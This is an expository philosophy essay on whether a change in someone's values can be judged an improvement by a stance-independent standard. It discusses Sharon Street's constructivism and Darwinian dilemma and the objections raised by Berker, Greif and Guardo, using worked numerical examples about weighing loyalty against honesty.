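# Stance-independent standards for judging whether a change in an agent's values is an improvement or a deterioration

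## What does it mean to say that a change in someone's values was an improvement?

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral and other evaluative claims mean, whether any of them are true, and what would make them true. One of its oldest disputes is about whether anything is worth caring about regardless of what people actually care about. This dispute bears on everyday judgments. When people say that a friend has mellowed, or that he lost his way after the divorce, they are ranking one set of values above another, and they need a standard to do so. The most obvious standards are the person's old values and their new ones, but judging by one usually gives the opposite result from judging by the other.

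Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes more than a decade of indecision about adopting a child. Pettigrew values time with friends more than the things parents spend their time on, but has watched friends reverse that preference after having children and thinks the same could well happen after an adoption. Pettigrew asks which of these values should guide the choice. Whether the parent's values would be better than the present ones, worse, or merely different is a separate question, since a sensible rule for choosing might give some weight to mistaken values.

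### Values, beliefs and conduct

A value change is a change in what a person treats as counting for or against things. Many apparent value changes are something else, such as a response to new information. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) imagine someone choosing between two lottery tickets with no preference for either. The person then learns that the left-hand ticket is the winner, and now wants that one. This preference is new, but it comes from combining the new information with a desire to win that the person already had. Strohmaier and Messerli call such a preference derived, and call one that rests on no other preference fundamental.

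Derived changes, in which a new belief leads to a new preference, are fairly easy to judge. If the belief is true, the new preference serves an aim that the person had before and after the change. Perhaps all apparent changes in values are derived, in which case most of the difficulty would disappear. Strohmaier and Messerli mention that possibility but argue that fundamental preferences do sometimes change.

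People can also behave better while their values stay the same. A father who finally manages to be patient with his children, as he always thought he should be, has not changed his values. *Moral progress*, a survey of the philosophical literature by Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), lists stronger moral motivation separately from changes in what people think is wrong, such as when people stopped condemning lending at interest. Circumstances can also improve without a change in attitudes. *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, gives falling child mortality as an example.

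### Standpoints and standards

A standpoint is the whole set of a person's values and judgements about reasons at a given time. "Reason" means a normative reason, a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, distinguishes normative reasons from whatever motivates someone. For example, a smoker may have a normative reason to stop but feel no inclination to.

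People can be wrong by their own standards. Hopster describes Laura, who orders bluefin tuna without knowing that the species is endangered. She cares about endangered species and about getting her facts right, so the order already conflicts with her own values. We can judge it a mistake using only those values and the facts about tuna.

A stance-independent standard would hold regardless of what anyone values or judges, including the person making the evaluation. A critic who condemns Laura's diet out of a personal love of the sea is not applying such a standard, because it depends entirely on the critic's own values, even though it is independent of Laura's.

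Realism is the view that some normative truths are stance-independent or, as Street (2006) puts it in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, that some evaluative truths "hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes". Realists often compare such truths to the fact that the Earth goes round the Sun, which is true whatever anyone thinks. Street rejects realism in favour of a form of constructivism, the view that normative truths are fixed by what follows from within the standpoint of valuing agents. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, frames the disagreement as the old question of whether people value things because they are valuable or things are valuable because people value them. Realists give the first answer and Street the second.

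Widespread agreement does not make a judgement stance-independent. Hopster uses the term "standpoint-invariance" for judgements that follow from many different standpoints. For example, every human standpoint very likely supports keeping one's hand out of a fire. That judgement would then be invariant among humans, but it might still be true because of what humans care about.

A normative standard specifies what there is reason to value or do, and so is meant to have authority over the person, whereas a descriptive measure records some feature of a person's values without ranking them. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, imagines plotting any culture's values as twenty-six numbers between −1 and +1, so that racial egalitarianism might be +0.8 in one society and −0.3 in another. With good enough records, historians could follow those numbers over centuries.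 To say that +0.8 is the right score would be a further, normative claim.

Consistency is also a descriptive measure if it only counts the conflicts among a person's values. Someone torn between loyalty and honesty can end the conflict by ceasing to care about honesty, and few people would call that an improvement. Prudence is a subtler case. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, treats the statement that someone led a prudent life as an objective claim rather than an evaluation, because it takes the person's own concept of the good as given. But Bricker adds that people's concepts of the good change, and that a person's concept at one time may clash radically with their concept at another. Using prudence to judge such a change therefore requires first choosing which concept to apply.

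### Loyalty and honesty: a worked example

Suppose Nora discovers a friend's fraud and can either conceal it or report it. In deciding, she weighs loyalty against honesty. She used to give loyalty a weight of 0.8 and honesty 0.2, but over ten years the weights have reversed. Her beliefs about the fraud and its victims are the same under either set of weights, so only her values differ.

| Option | Loyalty score | Honesty score | Total by the old weights | Total by the new weights |
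|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceal the fraud | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Report the fraud | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Each total is the loyalty score times its weight plus the honesty score times its weight. The old Nora would conceal, and the new Nora will report. Changing from concealing to reporting lowers the total by 6 points under the old weights and raises it by 6 under the new ones, so each set of weights favors the choice made by the Nora who holds it. Neither calculation contains an error of logic or fact.

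Averaging the two does not help much. Suppose the old Nora's totals get a share *w* and the new Nora's get the remaining 1 − *w*. Concealing then scores 2 + 6*w* and reporting scores 8 − 6*w*. With equal shares, both options score 5. Otherwise, the option preferred by the Nora with the larger share scores higher, which is concealing if *w* is more than half and reporting if it is less.

Even the tie depends on the assumption that a point means the same for both Noras. The numbers represent a person's preferences, and doubling all of them leaves those preferences unchanged. But doubling the new Nora's totals to 4 and 16 breaks the tie, because the equal average becomes 6 for concealing and 9 for reporting. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, calls assumptions of this kind controversial. Pettigrew, who defends a weighted average as a rule for making decisions, devotes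 a chapter to whether such comparisons are possible and the second part of the book to where the weights should come from.

Another approach is to ask how well each Nora does by her own values. The old Nora who conceals gets 8, and the new Nora who reports also gets 8, so this comparison ties too, on the same assumption about points. Even without a tie, it would show only how well a life fits someone's values, not how good those values are. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Police training would probably lead her to value conformity more, and police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her as she is. One could accept all of that and still think her values had got worse.

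### Four patterns of verdict

Nora's case is one of four that can arise when one asks for a verdict from each end of a change:

- **Both selves approve.** Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness in everything, yet wishes he cared a little more for frivolity. If time spent with a lighter-hearted friend has that effect, he will presumably be glad of it afterwards.
- **Both selves disapprove.** A man dreads that a long lawsuit will make him suspicious of everyone. It does, and he wishes it had not.
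- **Each self prefers itself.** Nora is an example. Another is Bykvist's philosopher, who can teach in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden and will come to prefer whichever life he takes up.
- **Each self prefers the other.** Bykvist's bachelor will wish he were single if he marries and will wish he were married if he stays single. Pettigrew's Cheragh knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards above the level of the novel, so she will regret writing it and will equally regret not writing it.

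When the two selves agree, an observer can report their verdict without choosing between them. Their agreement doesn't prove the verdict right, since both might approve of a change that is worse by a stance-independent standard. Bykvist finds a problem with relying on such agreement even in judgements about well-being. Someone might prefer the first of two lives whichever one they led. In the first life they feel neutral about how they live. In the second they like how they live, though they would like the first life even more. The first life is better for them by their preferences, but they are pleased with their own life only in the second. Bykvist therefore drops the preferences between lives and counts only how people feel about the life they are leading.

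If each self prefers the other, the person faces a miserable choice because they would regret either option. But neither self endorses its own position, so each has some reason, by its own standards, to reconsider.

When the old and new selves each prefer their own values, those values can't settle whether the change was an improvement. The old Nora finds no reason in her values to change, and the new Nora finds none in hers to change back. More information may not bring them to agree. Bykvist allows that it would in some cases. For example, a man who wants to be married only if he will go on wanting it will lose interest on learning that he won't. But ideals are not conditional in this way. Someone who wants to be honest in old age wants it even if they will have stopped caring about honesty by then. So telling the old Nora that she will not mind having betrayed her friend is no comfort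 to her, and may well make things worse.

### Why approval from the end point is weak evidence

People's confidence that their values have improved is questionable evidence that they have, because even though they have held both sets of values, they judge the change by the new set. Schwitzgebel gives a sceptic's version of this objection for whole societies, which is that people who accept the dominant moral views of their time will naturally find those views closer to the truth than earlier ones, and that an ancient Spartan would have said the same about Sparta. In *"Moral Progress" vs. the Simple Passage of Time*, Karnofsky reports a similar objection from readers, who thought it circular to judge the past by today's standards and find today better. Karnofsky still believes in progress, but insists that "improved" has to mean more than "changed".

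The same weakness affects a test for nudges, which are small interventions that steer people's choices. The test is whether the person nudged judges the nudge to be legitimate. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected in 2019, as Pettigrew recounts in a later article, that some nudges change people's values, and that they may approve afterwards only because of that change.

A small calculation illustrates how misleading it can be to judge changes in someone's values by the values they end up with. Suppose a person has ten values, each either yes or no. At each step, a coin toss resets one of the ten, chosen at random, which leaves it unchanged half the time. No value is better than its opposite, and nothing guides the process.

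Now compare the final values with those the person had *k* steps earlier. Each value has a 0.9 chance of escaping selection at any one step, and so a chance of 0.9^*k* of escaping throughout. A value that escaped is certain to match its final setting. A value that chance picked at least once matches with probability one half. The expected number of matches is therefore

10 × [0.9^*k* + ½(1 − 0.9^*k*)] = 5(1 + 0.9^*k*).

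Agreement with the final values is 10 out of 10 at the end, about 6.7 ten steps earlier, and about 5.6 twenty steps earlier. Further back it settles towards 5, the level of pure chance. To someone who takes their present values to be correct, this history looks like a long approach to the truth. The same formula works forwards from the beginning, where agreement with the original values drops from 10 to about 6.7 and then 5.6, so the person who started out would see steady decay.

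The calculation undermines the inference from approval to improvement, though it doesn't prove that anyone's values drift at random. Good evidence of improvement has to be more likely if the values improved than if they drifted randomly, and in both cases we should expect agents to approve of the values they end up with. For the same reason, disapproval by the standards of an agent's earlier values is poor evidence of deterioration. Schwitzgebel suggests looking instead for values to which different cultures keep returning, though any such pattern would itself be a descriptive finding.

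### Existence, knowledge and authority

If neither the old Nora nor the new one can settle whether her values improved, perhaps a stance-independent standard could. People who argue about such a standard often treat three questions as one, though they can have different answers.

*Does it exist?* In Nora's case, the question is whether there is a fact about how much weight loyalty and honesty deserve that would still hold if everybody weighed them differently. Moral nihilists deny that there is, since they think nothing is morally good or bad. Some cultural relativists also deny it because, as Sauer and colleagues report, they think there are only local frames of reference and no common one in which to compare them.

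A standard might exist that no one can know. Nora would have to look for it with her own judgement, which belongs to one of the two standpoints in dispute. The Blog of the APA mentions nihilists alongside moral sceptics, who hold that moral knowledge is impossible, because both lack a usable standard for judging progress. But a sceptic can accept that Nora may have improved a great deal without anyone being able to tell, whereas a nihilist thinks there was nothing for her to get right.

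*Would it have authority over her?* Suppose the fact is that honesty deserves a weight of 0.8, and the old Nora knows this but cares mostly about loyalty. She may ask what the fact has to do with her. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who looks for the source of moral obligation in the nature of rational agency, asks realists a similar question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), one can grant that the wrongness of deception is a normative fact and still ask how awareness of it rationally compels anyone not to deceive. Part of that question is psychological, about whether the fact would move Nora. The harder part is whether she would be making any mistake if it didn't.

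## Why does Sharon Street hold that standards exist only from within a valuing perspective?

Street answers the puzzle about the old Nora by denying that the kind of fact it involves could exist. To be mistaken about how much weight honesty deserves, Nora would have to fall short of some standard, and Street holds that people's own values set the only standards that apply to them.

Street's argument starts from the question of whether we value things because they are valuable, or they are valuable because we value them. Berker traces this question to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether an act is pious because the gods love it, or the gods love it because it is pious (*Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, 2014). Street answers that things are valuable "ultimately because we value them" (*Coming to Terms with Contingency*, 2012, quoted by Greif).

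Street says in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008) that it is easy to be wrong about one's own reasons and that people are wrong about them all the time. This would be impossible if valuing something were enough on its own to make it valuable. Most of her account explains how people can be mistaken when the standard comes only from their own values.

Street bases her account on judgements about reasons. Greif explains that she assumes any claim about what is good, right or just could be restated as a claim about what somebody has reason to do, so a complete theory of reasons would cover every normative question. She treats valuing something as the same thing as judging that one has reason to promote it. Berker's seminar handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) quotes her as saying that such judgements are "by their nature motivating", so a person who feels no motivation at all to be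 honest does not value honesty in her sense.

### From some reasons to all of them

Earlier constructivists used this approach for only some normative truths. John Rawls asked which principles of justice people would agree to if none of them knew what position they would occupy in society. That set-up already contains normative judgements, such as that people's social class shouldn't affect which principles they live under. Street calls such views restricted. On a restricted view, a judgement about justice is correct if it survives a specified kind of scrutiny from the standpoint of certain other judgements. *Applications in Metaethics* points out that those other judgements must also be correct, although Street's official definition doesn't state this requirement.

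Restricted constructivism doesn't explain what makes its starting points correct. A realist can accept everything Rawls says about justice and add that his starting points are stance-independent truths, so Socrates' question remains open. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) argues that constructivism can also be a metaethical view in its own right. She thinks the usual definition, in terms of a procedure, is inadequate, and proposes one in terms of the practical standpoint.

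Her own version, which Berker calls thoroughgoing constructivism, applies the test to every reason at once. A fact is a reason for an agent to do something if, and because, the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other judgements about reasons. None of those other judgements has to be correct beforehand, and each is tested in the same way against the rest. The same test applies to moral reasons. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), a Philosophical Disquisitions blog post on Street's article, summarises the view as a claim about moral reasons in particular: an agent has a moral reason to do something if it withstands scrutiny from the agent's other normative judgements.

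Greif compares this to Rawls's example of gambling. If people make a series of fair bets, any distribution of money that results is fair, and there is no separate standard of the right distribution to check it against. In the same way, whatever reasons follow from a person's standpoint are that person's reasons. The comparison has a limit, because the gamblers must actually place their bets, whereas people's reasons follow from their values whether or not they ever carry out Street's scrutiny.

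### How valuing sets a standard

Street illustrates the idea with two simple organisms. One consciously values only its own survival, and the other consciously values only its own death. Suppose each comes across a plant that is poisonous, though neither knows this. The first has a reason not to eat the plant, because eating it would defeat the one thing it values, while the second has a reason to eat it. If the plant were nutritious, each would have the opposite reason. They have these reasons whether or not they realise it, so each can be mistaken about what to eat.

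Neither organism can be mistaken in its basic value, since it has no other value to test that one against. On Street's view, if we said that the organism that values death has gone wrong, as most of us would be inclined to, we would be applying values of our own that have no bearing on the organism's reasons.

People have many values, so they can test each one against the others. In another of Street's examples, which Greif quotes, Alex weighs the pleasure of smoking against his future health. He also thinks he has strong reasons to accomplish certain projects in his seventies, which will require good health. By the standard of his own plans, he may be giving his health too little weight. Laura's mistake about the bluefin tuna came from ignorance of a fact, but Alex could know everything about smoking and still underestimate how much his health matters to him.

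Getting from values and facts to reasons requires a rule. In the plant example, the rule is that anyone with an end has a reason to take the necessary means to it. If that rule were itself a stance-independent truth about reasons, Street would have conceded realism on at least one point. She avoids this by treating the rule as constitutive, so that anyone who doesn't follow it isn't valuing at all. She compares this to the way a "parent" with no children isn't a parent. Greif gives the example of Joe, who announces that he absolutely must be home before midnight, knows that the last train is the only way to get there, and sees no reason to catch it. If Joe has all this clearly in mind at once, he isn't judging that he must be home. Another constitutive rule is that nobody can judge both that they have a reason to do something and that they have no reason to do it.

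A judgement passes scrutiny if it follows, by these rules, from the agent's other judgements and the non-normative facts. There can't be a rule that only kind values give people reasons, because a cruel person still values something. Street calls her constructivism Humean because she thinks nearly all the content of people's reasons comes from the particular values they happen to start with, whereas Korsgaard thinks some moral reasons follow simply from being an agent.

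### Judging a change from the inside

Street concludes that it is a mistake to ask whether a normative judgement is correct "in the utter abstract". A judgement can be correct only from some standpoint, and for judgements about what someone has reason to do, that standpoint is the person's own. If Nora's friends argue about whether she has reason to report the fraud, the answer depends on her values, not theirs. Berker adds that, for Street, people's reasons at a given time depend on their judgements at that time. Nora's reasons now may therefore differ from the ones she had ten years ago.

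Many changes still count as improvements on this account. Suppose Alex comes to give his future health more weight and keeps his plans for his seventies. Those plans support the change both before and after it, so he has corrected a mistake. Nora's change could also be a correction. Her table of weights covered only loyalty and honesty, but a real Nora would care about other things, such as what sort of person her friend becomes. If she always cared about that, and if shielding people from the consequences of fraud tends to make them worse, then even the old Nora had some reason to give honesty more weight. For someone with different background values, the same reversal could be a deterioration.

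Now suppose that a change replaces the whole standpoint, so that the organism that valued survival comes to value only its own death. The new value will probably kill it, which gave it a reason to avoid the change beforehand and gives it a reason to be glad of the change afterwards. Each verdict on the change withstands scrutiny from its own standpoint. On Street's view, there is no answer to the question of which verdict is correct independently of any standpoint.

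This gives Street an easy reply to Korsgaard's question about authority. If Nora has a reason to be more honest, it comes from things she already cares about, so she can hardly ask what it has to do with her. But the same view leaves people without a standard in the cases where they most want one, when the old and new values are each consistent but have too little in common to settle which are better.

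It can also be hard to tell whether someone's values have changed at all. Greif imagines that Alex accepts everything his plans imply about smoking, says "To hell with it!" and lights another cigarette. Alex may be underestimating the importance of his health, which would be a mistake by his own standards, or he may now care less about his seventies, in which case his standards have changed and he is making no mistake. Greif finds nothing in Street's account that distinguishes these cases, and concludes that Street isn't entitled to say that people misjudge the importance of their own values.

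I would not go that far on Street's behalf or against her, a defender might say, because Alex's other behaviour is evidence.

Alex might keep saving for his projects and hide his cigarettes in shame, or he might cancel the projects without regret. Either response would be some evidence of what he values. In some cases, though, the evidence won't settle whether he has breached his values or changed them. The difference matters because, on Street's account, he is open to criticism for breaching his values but not for changing them.

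### From "by her own lights" to "has a reason"

Street claims to reach this point without any substantive normative assumption, meaning one about what people really have reason to do. She describes her work as "descriptive philosophical analysis" of what valuing is. If she were right about that, anyone who understood valuing, including realists, would be committed to her view.

Berker argues that a normative assumption slips in at the last step. *Applications in Metaethics* breaks the reasoning into four claims. Here they are applied to Ines, who thinks she must get to Rome immediately:

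- C1: If Ines judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, judges that flying is the only way to do it, and attends to the matter in full awareness, then she judges that she has a reason to fly.
- C2: If Ines judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and flying really is the only way, then by her own lights she has a reason to fly, even if she doesn't know that it is the only way.
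- C3: In the same circumstances, the judgement that she has a reason to fly withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements.
- C4: In the same circumstances, she has a reason to fly.

Berker has some doubts about the wording of C1 but is willing to treat the first three claims as conceptual truths. C4, however, omits the words "by her own lights". To show that this matters, Berker considers judgements about someone else. Suppose Ines judges that her brother has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and flying is the only way he could do it. Then by her lights he has a reason to fly, and that judgement withstands scrutiny from her standpoint. But it doesn't follow that he has a reason to fly, because Ines may be wrong about whether he needs to be in Rome.

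Street would agree about the brother, because she thinks his reasons depend on his own values, not his sister's. She could say that this is why the inference works for Ines but not for him. But that reply assumes that people's own judgements determine their reasons, which is what the argument was meant to establish. A realist can understand what valuing is and still deny this. Berker claims only that nobody can reach C4 without a normative intuition, not that C4 is false. He reports that by 2011 Street no longer thought her account was a conceptual truth. If it isn't, her claim that all standards are internal needs some other support, just as the realist's claim does.

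### Which values count when they conflict?

The same difficulty arises when people's values conflict. In one of Street's examples, Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is dangerously allergic (fatally, in Berker's version). If judging that you have conclusive reason to pursue an end always gave you conclusive reason to take the means to it, Beth would have conclusive reason both to eat the chili and not to eat it, which is impossible.

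Street resolves the conflict in favour of the judgement that is more deeply Beth's. Depth depends on how strongly she holds the judgement and how central it is to her whole web of normative judgements. This presumably gives the right answer in Beth's case, since few people care more about a bowl of chili than about staying alive.

Berker asks how strength and centrality should combine. Suppose we could score each from 0 to 1, and the old Nora's loyalty scores 0.9 for strength but only 0.3 for centrality, while her honesty scores 0.55 for both. Loyalty comes out ahead if we add the scores (1.2 to 1.1), but honesty does if we multiply them (about 0.30 to 0.27). Whether Nora's change corrected a mistake could then depend on which formula we use. Berker thinks the idea of a depth score is absurd, but uses it to argue that two people could disagree about the formula without either being confused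 about what valuing is. Street also doesn't explain what happens when one deep judgement conflicts with several shallower ones, or when someone judges that they ought to do something and also that they ought not to make that judgement.

Greif's Formality Objection is that people can reach different conclusions depending on which of their values they consider first. Joe values long-term health and also enjoys smoking. If he starts from health, he concludes that he should give up cigarettes, and if he starts from smoking, he concludes that he needn't live so long. Street tells him to start from whatever he holds most strongly. Greif asks whether that rule is constitutive of valuing, as the rule about means and ends is supposed to be. It seems not to be, because if Joe cares more about his health but starts from the cigarettes anyway, he is reasoning badly but still valuing something. And if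 breaking the rule meant he had stopped valuing, he could never underestimate his own values, which Street insists people can do.

Without the rule, Joe's reasons depend on an arbitrary starting point, and Street accepts that in such a case there would be no fact about what his reasons are. Joe could avoid this result if his standpoint happened to include a judgement about which values to consider first, but Greif doubts that many people have such a judgement.

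Street replies that giving priority to the deepest values doesn't introduce a value of her own, because we are asking about Beth's reasons, and Beth is, "in an important sense, to be identified with" her strongest and most central values. This partly answers Greif. If depth determines whose reasons we are asking about, Joe can break the rule and still be valuing, because the rule was never a condition of valuing. The reply is less effective against Berker, who objects that the claim that people's identity determines their reasons is itself a substantive normative claim. Someone might think, for instance, that Joe has just as much reason to heed a marginal value as a central one.

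The reply also has an awkward consequence for changes in values. If Nora is identified with her deepest values, and those values changed, then "Nora's reasons" refers to one set of values before the change and another after it. Beth has a single standpoint with a conflict inside it, so asking whose reasons are in question settles her case. Asking this about Nora still leaves us to choose between her old standpoint and her new one.

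### Is constructivism true from every standpoint?

Street's constructivism also has to apply to itself, which raises a worry that Guardo sets out in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. If constructivism is true, every judgement about practical reasons is true or false only relative to a standpoint. Constructivism seems to be such a judgement, so it too is true only relative to a standpoint. A realist can then say that it is false relative to the realist's own standpoint, and remain a realist.

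Street answers that constructivism follows from every possible standpoint, so no realist can escape it this way. This would be the one exception to her general view that nothing much follows from valuing as such. She rests the claim on her Darwinian dilemma, an argument that realists cannot explain how evolution could have led people to stance-independent truths about value without accepting either scepticism or bad science. She thinks the dilemma is sound whatever values one starts from.

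Berker objects that even if constructivism did follow from every standpoint, that would establish its truth only if we already accepted Street's test of truth. Similarly, someone defending a theory on which begging the question is not a fallacy could argue that the theory is true because it is true, and that this argument is acceptable by the theory's own standards. The argument would not persuade anyone else.

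Guardo uses another part of Street's work to argue that constructivism does not follow from every standpoint. Street is also a constructivist about epistemic reasons, which are reasons for belief that bear on whether the belief is true. On her view, then, what people ought to believe also depends on their standpoint. But the Darwinian dilemma relies on two principles about what people ought to believe. The first is that people should conclude that most of our evaluative judgements very probably have nothing to do with the truth if they accept premises that imply this. The second is that we should choose between scientific hypotheses by the usual virtues, such as parsimony, clarity and explanatory power.

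Guardo then imagines a believer called Shannon, whose standpoint supports neither principle. She usually believes what her other beliefs make very likely, but she makes an exception for conclusions that would leave her severely depressed, such as scepticism about value. She also doesn't compare scientific hypotheses in the usual way. If Street is right about epistemic reasons, the Darwinian dilemma gives Shannon no reason to become a constructivist.

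Street could try to rule Shannon out by saying that anyone who reasons like this doesn't really have beliefs, much as Joe with his train doesn't really judge that he must get home. Guardo finds this implausible, because Shannon, though very odd, follows the evidence most of the time. Accepting the principle about scientific hypotheses is even less likely to be a condition of having beliefs, since people had beliefs long before anyone compared scientific hypotheses. So Street has to give up either her constructivism about epistemic reasons or the claim that constructivism follows from every standpoint. Guardo would give up the latter.

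She could fall back on the claim that constructivism follows from the standpoints of all the realists who actually exist, none of whom is much like Shannon. Guardo says that Street was inclined towards this option when they discussed the problem. But an example of Berker's suggests that this may not work either. Berker imagines an investigator whose deepest normative conviction is that even a perfectly consistent torturer has no conclusive reason to torture people for fun. Constructivism implies that such a torturer could have one. Street's own rule is that the deeper judgement prevails when two conflict, so this investigator should reject constructivism, however good the scientific arguments for it. It seems plausible that some actual realists are like this.

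Guardo prefers to deny that constructivism is a judgement about practical reasons in the relevant sense, because it isn't a claim about what any particular agent should do. It does affect which judgements about reasons are true, but so do many facts that aren't judgements about reasons, such as whether someone likes chocolate. Constructivism could then be true without being true relative to anybody's standpoint. This position is consistent, but it has an odd implication, which Guardo accepts. Some possible people would be wrong to think that certain values are better than others regardless of what anyone cares about, even though they would have conclusive reason to think so by their own standards of belief.

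## Does the evolutionary argument rule out a standard outside all valuing?

Nora's weights for loyalty and honesty reversed, with honesty rising from 0.2 to 0.8. Realists can say that her values improved if they moved closer to a correct weight for honesty, one that doesn't depend on what anyone values or on what the old and new Nora think of each other. If the correct weight is 0.6, she went from being off by 0.4 to being off by 0.2, so her values improved. If it is 0.4, the same change made them worse.

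A stance-independent truth can still be about somebody's values. Street gives the example of Hitler, who would not have been morally depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. Realists hold that, given what he did value, he was depraved regardless of what he or anyone else thinks about it. In the same way, whether Nora improved depends on what her values were and are, but not on anyone's opinion of them.

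Street's Darwinian dilemma is meant to show that nobody should believe in stance-independent truths about value. It starts from the question of how people came to have their values.

### How natural selection influenced human values

Her first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A creature that treated danger as a reason to do something, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave few descendants. Most people's values are roughly what one would expect from this. They think they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Hardly anyone makes the opposite judgements, such as that a good turn is a reason to harm whoever did it. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help others that have groomed them or shared food, which suggests that some of these tendencies are older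 than human reasoning.

Street thinks that selection acted on simple tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its young, rather than on moral opinions. These tendencies influenced the judgements that people later learned to make. Culture and reflection can take people a long way from these tendencies, but she thinks that if the tendencies had been very different, the judgements would have been too. If humans had evolved more like social insects, for example, they might care about their own survival only as far as it was useful to the community. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative, and says that her argument holds only if they are roughly right.

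### Coincidence or tracking

Realists have to explain how this influence relates to the independent truths. One option is to say that selection pushed people's values in directions that had nothing to do with what is valuable. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat could reach Bermuda by luck, but there are far more places it could end up instead. Most of our evaluative judgements would then probably be mistaken.

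The obvious reply is that people can correct their values by reflecting on them, and have rejected many of them over thousands of years of doing so. Street agrees that reflection has changed people's values a great deal, but argues that it can't solve this problem, because people can only test some of their values against others. If the values they started with were unreliable, so are the ones they use for testing.

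The other option is that selection favoured people who could recognise evaluative truths. Derek Parfit, a prominent realist, suggested to Street that selection might have favoured an ability to respond to reasons, just as it favoured speed in cheetahs. Street calls this the tracking account. Because it is a scientific hypothesis, it has to be compared with others, and she thinks what she calls the adaptive link account is better. On that account, judgements about reasons helped our ancestors by linking their circumstances to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. People who thought they should care for their children left more descendants because they did care for them. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the thought was true.

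Street gives three reasons for preferring the adaptive link account. It is simpler, because it doesn't mention independent truths. It is also clearer, because noticing an independent moral truth has no obvious advantage of the kind an animal gets from noticing a fire or a predator. Finally, it explains more, including tendencies that many people now reject, such as helping outsiders less than members of one's own group. Ancestors with this bias gave more of their help to relatives and to people likely to return it. A defender of the tracking account can hardly say that the bias evolved because outsiders really do matter less. However, Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account are flawed.

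Some realists identify evaluative facts with natural facts, perhaps facts about suffering, which animals might well have evolved to detect. Street replies that we would still have to work out which natural facts are the evaluative ones, and two communities might use the word "good" for different facts. These realists propose to work it out from our existing moral judgements, but natural selection has influenced those too, so the dilemma arises again.

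Another suggestion is that moral insight is a by-product of some other ability, as skill in astrophysics presumably is. Street thinks that an ability as specialised as moral insight is no more likely to arise by accident than a fully developed eye. Berker finds the suggestion more promising if moral insight comes from a general ability, such as reasoning about what makes things true, that people can also apply to moral questions.

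Pain is a harder case for Street, because it seems bad whatever anyone's values are. She asks realists to define it. If pain is a sensation that people could enjoy, then a patient who enjoys it because of a drug has no obvious reason to want it to stop. If pain is by definition a sensation that the sufferer reacts against, its badness depends partly on that reaction, which is itself an evaluative attitude. A realist could accept this and still hold that the whole experience, including the reaction, is bad regardless of what anyone judges. That would be a more modest realism than the one Street attacks, and it would have few implications for loyalty and honesty.

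Street acknowledges that her dilemma applies to any cause that greatly influenced people's values, not just evolution, if science can explain that influence better without mentioning evaluative truths. We can therefore raise the same problem about Nora's ten years. Perhaps she took a job with auditors and came to admire them. Unless their influence on her had something to do with how much honesty really matters, it gives us no reason to think she was approaching the truth.

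### When approval is no evidence

Suppose Nora now thinks that her values have improved. How much should her opinion affect ours? By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence,

odds of improvement after hearing her = odds before × P(she approves, if she improved) ÷ P(she approves, if she didn't).

The last two terms form the likelihood ratio. If people like Nora approve 90% of the time when their values have improved and 45% of the time when they haven't, the ratio is 2, and her approval raises even odds of improvement to 2 to 1. If they approve 90% of the time in both cases, the ratio is 1 and her approval doesn't change the odds. Our own verdict on her doesn't change them either, if the causes of our values would have led us to it whether or not it was true.

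If selection bore no relation to the truth and nothing has corrected for it, the ratio is 1 for evaluative judgements in general. The judgements are then no evidence either way, which does not mean that they are probably wrong. To show that most of them are wrong, Street also has to assume that a huge number of possible sets of values were about equally likely to be correct before we considered which ones seem right to us. In Nora's case, the question is only which of two weightings is closer to the truth, so if we began with even odds, we would stay undecided.

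The meaning of the second probability is also unclear. Many realists think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, just as seven could not have been even. If honesty does matter more than loyalty, there may be no possible situation in which it matters less and Nora still approves of her change. Berker therefore takes Street to be asking about everything we can conceive of without contradiction, whether or not it is really possible. Berker objects that this demand would also threaten our knowledge of ordinary objects, because we can conceive of causation working quite differently from how we think it does.

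Realists could still use the ratio to express their uncertainty, as a mathematician might ask how often a colleague's hunches are right. The mathematician can estimate this by checking the hunches against proofs, but to estimate how often people like Nora approve of real improvements, we would already need to know which changes were improvements.

### From ignorance to non-existence

There could be a correct weight for honesty even if nobody's judgement were evidence of what it is, just as a room has a temperature even if every thermometer in it is broken. Berker points out that Street's argument therefore supports only the conclusion that either there are no independent evaluative truths, or there are some and we don't know them.

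To get from there to the first conclusion, Street needs a further premise, which is that we are not hopelessly ignorant about value. Her argument then runs as follows:

1. If evaluative truths are independent of our attitudes, most of our evaluative judgements are probably wrong.
2. Most of our evaluative judgements are not wrong.
3. So evaluative truths are probably not independent of our attitudes.

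Street thinks that antirealists, who deny that there are evaluative truths independent of our attitudes, can easily explain why so many of our judgements are right. On their view, selection and other causes gave people their initial attitudes, and the truth about value depends on which attitudes survive when people examine them against one another. So it is no coincidence that breaking one's bones is bad and that evolution led us to think so.

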